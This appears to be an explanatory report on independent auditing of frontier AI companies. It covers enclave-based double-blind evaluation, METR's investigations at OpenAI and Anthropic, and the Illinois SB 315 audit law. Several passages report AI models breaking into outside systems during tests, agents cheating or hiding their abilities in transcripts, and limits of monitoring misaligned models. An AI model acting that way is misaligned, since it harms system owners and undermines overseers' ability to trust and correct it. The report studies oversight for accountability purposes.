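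1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and the evaluation code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side requests the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code must fit together closely, the sides exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practice with.
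5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, with any sensitive parts blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's visible code, checks the proof that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side or sides they agreed on.

OpenMined, the nonprofit whose PySyft software coordinated the process, describes it in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The enclave hid both the questions and the model's responses from Google. According to MINT Research, AVERI decrypted and graded the responses itself and gave Google a confidential report. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions. In a 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute, OpenMined had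 used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind that with double-blind evaluation, neither side has to hand over its secrets. They expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by governments.

The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed, according to NVIDIA's measurements of its chips, not the pilot. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger burden.

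AVERI still had to trust Google. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude, and here the cloud provider was part of the company being tested.

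The model ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many chips working together, a setup Trask and colleagues plan to try next. The published procedure also has no step for comparing the uploaded weights with those Google uses to serve customers, so an auditor would need a separate check to rule out a specially prepared model. AVERI saw only questions and answers, so the pilot made black-box testing more secure but didn't give the auditor deeper access.

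Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned something about the method but not how safe Gemini is. Brundage had said AVERI's pilots aim to go "from 0 to 1", and this one succeeded by that standard.

### How can an auditor know what is missing?

An enclave protects the material a company puts into it, but the company may have left something out. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. It is hard to solve because small actions can have large consequences. An engineer can disable a safety feature with a simple change, and a thief can carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick.

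Honest companies can also leave things out by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three and disclosed them in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing for outside scrutiny, but if it had sent METR only the transcripts from the first search, METR would have had little chance of noticing that others were missing.

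Compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power, can expose a large hidden training run, but not a stolen copy of the weights or a handful of bad transcripts. It is also technically difficult, and in less demanding audits the auditor will probably have to trust the company's figures.

Whistleblowers can report activities that use little computing power. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees and bounties for those who reveal important omissions. But somebody has to know about the problem and be willing to report it, and Anthropic's employees could not have reported an incident that no one had noticed. Auditors can also sample logs at random and compare a company's private documents with its public ones.

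Cryptography may eventually help. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else, but such proofs currently take too much computing power for large-scale use. They also cover only data and operations specified in advance, so they can't reveal a system the company never mentioned. For now, an auditor can realistically hope only to limit how much might be missing.

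### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

When METR investigated the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let it examine a lot of raw evidence about a narrow subject. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, planned to spend two days at OpenAI in late July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

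That was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI models, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. OpenAI, the company being audited, controlled how fast METR could process the material. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, note that METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its processing limit, from 40 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute to 400 million.

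Hall and Thompson also tested AI reviewers on transcripts that people had already labeled. With false alarms on 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best reviewers caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the cases in which a model hid its abilities. Trying to catch everything produced many more false alarms. Auditors may therefore be able to use AI reviewers to estimate how common a problem is, but not to guarantee that they have found every case.

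OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate. The agreed scope left out the origins of the behavior in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment during editing and redaction.

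METR wants deeper access for thorough investigations. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

In October, METR examined a broader question with much less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker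 than the public evidence suggested.

The withheld examples lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring, an important safeguard, but didn't change its overall conclusion. This supports Brundage's argument for confidential access, since someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. But the reviewers depended on evidence that Anthropic had selected and summarized, while the team at OpenAI could check its conclusions against raw transcripts.

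### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies to verify a slowdown. Krywko reports that the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but not findings that were merely unfavorable.

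Chiodo called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He said a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical.

Chiodo and Edwards also worry that embedded evaluators will grow too close to the company. Chiodo imagines them getting a badge and a desk, going to staff drinks on Fridays and then struggling to criticize people who have become almost friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei's promises about publication don't address this. Brundage and colleagues point out that embedded inspectors already work in major American banks and nuclear power plants, but those inspectors, unlike the evaluators at Anthropic, have a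 regulator's authority behind them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon tested the redaction objection. It drew on extensive confidential data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

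In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The right to redact did not stop METR from publishing this criticism, so Chiodo's verdict looks too pessimistic.

Edwards's concern is harder to dismiss. Information that would help other developers is commercially valuable to Anthropic, and it is also dangerous to release if faster AI progress is dangerous. An outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for commercial reasons. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where they would most want to check it.

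Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redaction to arbitration or a standards body. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the auditor would confirm that the public summary was fair.

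## What do industry and other critics object to, and how well do the objections hold?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Most of industry's current objections to auditing came up in the fight over the state's law, SB 315.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to undergo audits if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious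 crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.

From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework for managing such risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses internal controls. The audit covers the framework, the reports that companies must publish with new models, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company may pay the auditor but can't tie the fee to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

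The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The act entitles state officials only to the redacted copy, and it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Brundage and colleagues want much broader auditing than the Illinois audit, which doesn't cover emotional dependence on chatbots or developers with very capable models but modest revenue. A House bill from Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined audits of large frontier developers with child protection plans that would also have applied to large chatbot providers. SB 315 kept the audits but left out the child protection plans, and AVERI still endorsed it.

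### Who supported the law and who fought it

Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House 110–0. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said the bill would "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet", according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Brundage similarly argues that careful companies lose out unless their rivals must be audited too. Requests from Anthropic and others shaped the amendments, which moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, according to WTTW News's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

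The trade groups opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple and Amazon as partners, asked legislators to oppose it too. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, told WIRED that the bill would expose sensitive systems to untested auditors under a regime "that's all liability and no standards". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Governor Pritzker for a veto, and its *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) singled out the audit requirement. NetChoice also singled out that requirement, telling the governor that he could strike the audit clause alone if he liked the rest of the bill.

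A trade group's letter is weak evidence of what any one member thinks. Google, for example, was a partner of Chamber of Progress the same summer it let AVERI test a Gemini model.

The White House objects to states writing the rules. President Trump has signed several executive orders to unwind AI regulation, including state regulation, arguing that a "patchwork" of rules could hold the country back in its race with China. But the White House also has an accord with AI companies on hiring safety auditors, which suggests it does not oppose auditing.

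### Would audits cost too much or slow companies down?

NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that every dollar spent on compliance comes out of AI capabilities and safety research, and that startups would suffer most. The point about startups does not hold for this law, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue does not need an audit unless its affiliates' revenue brings it over that threshold. An AAL-2 audit, at about $1 million, would cost the smallest covered company about 0.2% of its annual revenue. An AAL-1 audit would cost it at most 0.12%, and the act does not clearly require anything beyond AAL-1.

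An audit costs a company more than the auditor's fee. Staff have to gather records, sit for interviews and set up secure access, and the most useful people to interview are probably the ones the company can least spare. But a company of this size could afford these internal costs even if they came to several times the fee.

The objection that audits would delay releases is stronger against Brundage's full proposal than against the Illinois law. The law requires one audit a year, on a schedule unconnected to releases, so no product has to wait for an audit. Brundage and colleagues also want new releases to trigger reviews, and developers now release models every few weeks or months. To limit delays, they propose, among other things, automating audit procedures wherever feasible. Automation should help with repeated tests of a model, but much less with judging whether a safety committee did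 its job.

NetChoice also predicted that AI development would leave for friendlier states, but moving probably would not exempt a company from the act. The act's definition of a developer does not depend on where the company has its offices, and its registration rule applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in Illinois. To avoid that rule, a company would also have to give up its Illinois customers.

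The trade groups did not mention that the low fines give companies little financial reason to hire a thorough auditor when a cheaper one would satisfy the law. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit.

### Are there enough auditors?

Jeremy Kudon, who directs the industry group American Innovators Network, said that no company in the United States is accredited to audit frontier models (Beecher Local, *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*, 2026). He is right, but the objection is weaker than it seems because no established accreditation exists. The act instead requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who know frontier model safety.

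Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed the bill, told WIRED that companies could use the Big Four accounting firms or members of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR, Transluce and AVERI. AVERI, however, has no plans to become an auditing firm. The Big Four have many staff and long experience of checking records, but they would have to recruit from the small pool of frontier safety evaluators. METR and its peers already employ some of those people, and under the White House agreement every leading company will be looking for them at once.

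Supporters reply that demand for audits will produce more auditors. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the trade groups' argument weak, because the 2028 start gives auditors time to prepare and the law itself will encourage people to enter the field. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski is less confident that a law can do this alone. He argues that only institutions can produce trustworthy professionals, as they did for other kinds of assurance, and hopes Chicago will build such an institution for AI.

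Brundage and his coauthors concede that auditors are in short supply. They want the number to grow "at a rapid pace without compromising quality", but faster growth makes quality harder to maintain. Few companies meet the Illinois thresholds, so there will probably be enough auditors in 2028 to sign off competently on each report, though there may well not be enough to examine every company in depth. The shortage is a good reason to expect modest audits at first, but not to go without audits, since people won't train as auditors if no one is hiring them.

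### Auditing without agreed standards

The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". NetChoice's main objection is that none exist for frontier AI safety, so companies must hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk fines. The Consumer Technology Association's *Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315* makes a similar point and adds that the law does not distinguish between models that pose a foreseeable catastrophic risk and models that pose little risk.

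Standards for how to audit are different from standards for what is safe. Accountants have long had general rules on evidence, documentation and independence that they apply to matters other than financial statements. An auditor can use these rules to check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework. Judging whether those were the right tests is much harder, and experts disagree about it, but the Illinois audit mostly doesn't require that judgment because it holds each company to its own framework.

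Some of the complaints do not match the law that passed. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice asked how an auditor could decide whether a risk is "unreasonable" or whether a child has suffered severe distress. Neither test appears in the enacted safety provisions. "Meaningful human oversight" does appear, but only in the definition of a catastrophic risk, so no auditor has to certify that a company's oversight is meaningful.

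NetChoice has a stronger objection, which is that the act creates no path to better standards. Illinois set up no accreditation scheme and no body to inspect auditors' work, although its emergency management agency must report every year from 2029 and can recommend changes to the law. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a start, and the NYU Stern center suggests that the agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Issuing guidance would cost little, and the agency has more than a year to do it.

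NetChoice proposed studying whether qualified auditors and standards exist, or realistically could, and requiring audits only once they exist. Brundage's 2020 report was similarly cautious, but six years later the field still had no generally accepted criteria, which suggests that waiting does not produce them. Illinois has in effect chosen to let auditors work out the standards on real companies, which will make the early reports worse.

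### Fifty states, fifty audits?

A company that had to satisfy several incompatible audits would waste money and learn little, but so far this has not happened. Davis Wright Tremaine found that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Neither of those laws requires an audit, partly because the industry prevailed in both states. Advocates had pushed for audits in each, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* recounts, and New York's legislature had passed a version of the requirement before negotiators removed it under heavy industry influence.

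OpenAI wants more states to adopt the common template until it amounts to a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". A federal law would be simpler, and the Illinois act allows for one. Once the state designates a federal regime with equivalent audits and incident reporting, a company can comply with the Illinois act by meeting the federal rules. The act makes no such provision for another state's audit, so the objection would be stronger if California, say, required a different one.

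In September 2026 California enacted AB 1405, which concerns the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters (2026). In Congress, a draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would assign audits to state-licensed private verifiers, according to Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, prefers federal examiners. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) says accredited private verifiers might assist later, but the government "alone imposes every binding consequence".

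ARI's plan challenges Brundage more than the patchwork complaint does. ARI accepts nearly everything he says about companies checking themselves but concludes that government should do the checking. If Congress paid for a large, expert inspectorate, Brundage's case for private auditors would rest mainly on his worry about concentrating power in governments.

### Passing by promising little

Other critics think audits are too lenient on companies. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each major model can help with biological weapons, and to delay release if the score passes a stated limit. Another promises only to "consider appropriate testing". If the first developer skips the test on one model, its auditor reports a material deviation, while the second can do almost no testing and still get a clean report.

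The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights supports the law but points out that companies can make commitments too vague to audit. It quotes an actual commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", that no auditor could find a company to have broken. The act increases the incentive to be vague, because companies can be fined for failing to follow their own frameworks and a vague framework is harder to violate.

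Illinois limits this somewhat by requiring frameworks to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders would see if it weakened its commitments. But the act requires companies only to describe their approach to each subject and doesn't specify how good that approach must be.

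Companies would find it harder to pass the kind of audit Brundage and colleagues want this way, because auditors would apply outside standards and choose the criteria themselves. Brundage said in 2025 that governance needs standards, incentives and evidence, and Illinois supplies evidence, modest incentives and very few standards. The NYU Stern center wants other states to set minimum standards for the frameworks. This is the right fix, but it would require those states to address the disagreement about what is safe, which the Illinois audit was designed to avoid.

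### Audit washing

NetChoice warned that audits against vague terms would become "theater". Academic critics who want much stronger regulation share this worry, which they call audit washing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, explains that a poor audit can be worse than none if it lends credibility to a bad system. It also examines how a standard's design can contribute to this problem when an audit can be read as meeting the wording without achieving what the standard's writers intended.

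New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but researchers have found that an audit might satisfy the law while giving an incomplete picture of the bias. Illinois has left room for the same problem. An auditor there could interview a few managers, read the paperwork and truthfully report substantial compliance, and a newspaper could then report that the company's AI had passed a safety audit.

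The AALs are Brundage's main defense against this. Readers of a report marked AAL-1 would know that the auditor had mostly taken the company's word. The Illinois act requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so experts can judge an audit's depth, but it doesn't require a simple grade that a customer or journalist could use. Adding one would be an easy improvement.

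The accounting scholar Michael Power describes a deeper problem, the "regress of mistrust," which *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applies to AI. People who distrust a company hire auditors, then distrust the auditors and arrange for someone to audit them. Brundage's proposed "auditor of auditors" is this extra layer. The regress does not have to go on forever, because a second team that repeats an audit and gets the same answer provides evidence about the first team's reliability. But Power's criticism stands if the overseer only reads the auditors' paperwork and doesn't repeat some of the audits.

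Brundage and his coauthors list the risk that auditing will "devolve into a checkbox exercise" as an urgent challenge, and they want funders to pay for public assessments of the quality of audits. Illinois has no such assessments arranged for 2028.

### What happens after a bad report?

Birhane and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed what audits by law firms, journalists, civil society groups and governments had each achieved. One legal group, Foxglove, had forced the disclosure of secret contracts. Summarizing their work, *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the British data regulator's fine against TikTok for misusing children's data. It also repeats their warning that powerful interests can use audits to create an impression of accountability. Therefore, besides measuring how a system performs, auditing needs someone willing and able to act on the result.

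In Illinois that person is the attorney general. An audit that finds a company breaking its own framework gives the state most of what it needs to prove a case, because the breach is itself a violation. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and a far smaller share for the largest. The attorney general cannot use the audit clause to stop a release, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. The fine would not deter a company that expected to earn billions from a model, but bad press might, since the company has to publish the report on its website.

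Brundage relies more on buyers and insurers, who can refuse to do business with a badly audited company. He and his colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for health and defense, and to require frontier companies that sell to them to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. They also want regulators to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies. A lost defense contract could easily cost more than any fine in the Illinois act. But these consequences depend on officials and insurers who do not yet demand audits, and a government eager to use the best model may ignore a bad report about it.

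### Legal protection in return for an audit

Companies might accept audits more readily if a good report protected them from lawsuits. The Consumer Technology Association complained that SB 315 "lacks a clear safe harbor", a rule that protects people from legal penalties if they meet certain conditions. OpenAI had earlier backed another Illinois bill that would have let AI developers avoid liability for catastrophic harm. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has since called supporting the whole bill an oversight and told WIRED that the company never supported the liability shield.

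Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for researchers and auditors who act in good faith, so that a company could not sue someone for testing its model. Auditors would have to follow best practice to qualify. Brundage and colleagues insist that these protections should not create a liability gap, in which people suffer harm and nobody has to pay.

If an AAL-1 report were enough to earn a developer a broad liability shield, the developer could pass an audit that can't detect deliberate concealment and be protected against claims for a disaster costing more than $1 billion. It would also lose one of its strongest reasons to be careful, and its insurer would have little reason to care whether the audit was any good.

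Illinois avoided this bargain. Its act creates no new right to sue, but it preserves all existing rights and remedies, so people harmed by a company's model can still sue even if the company passed its audit.
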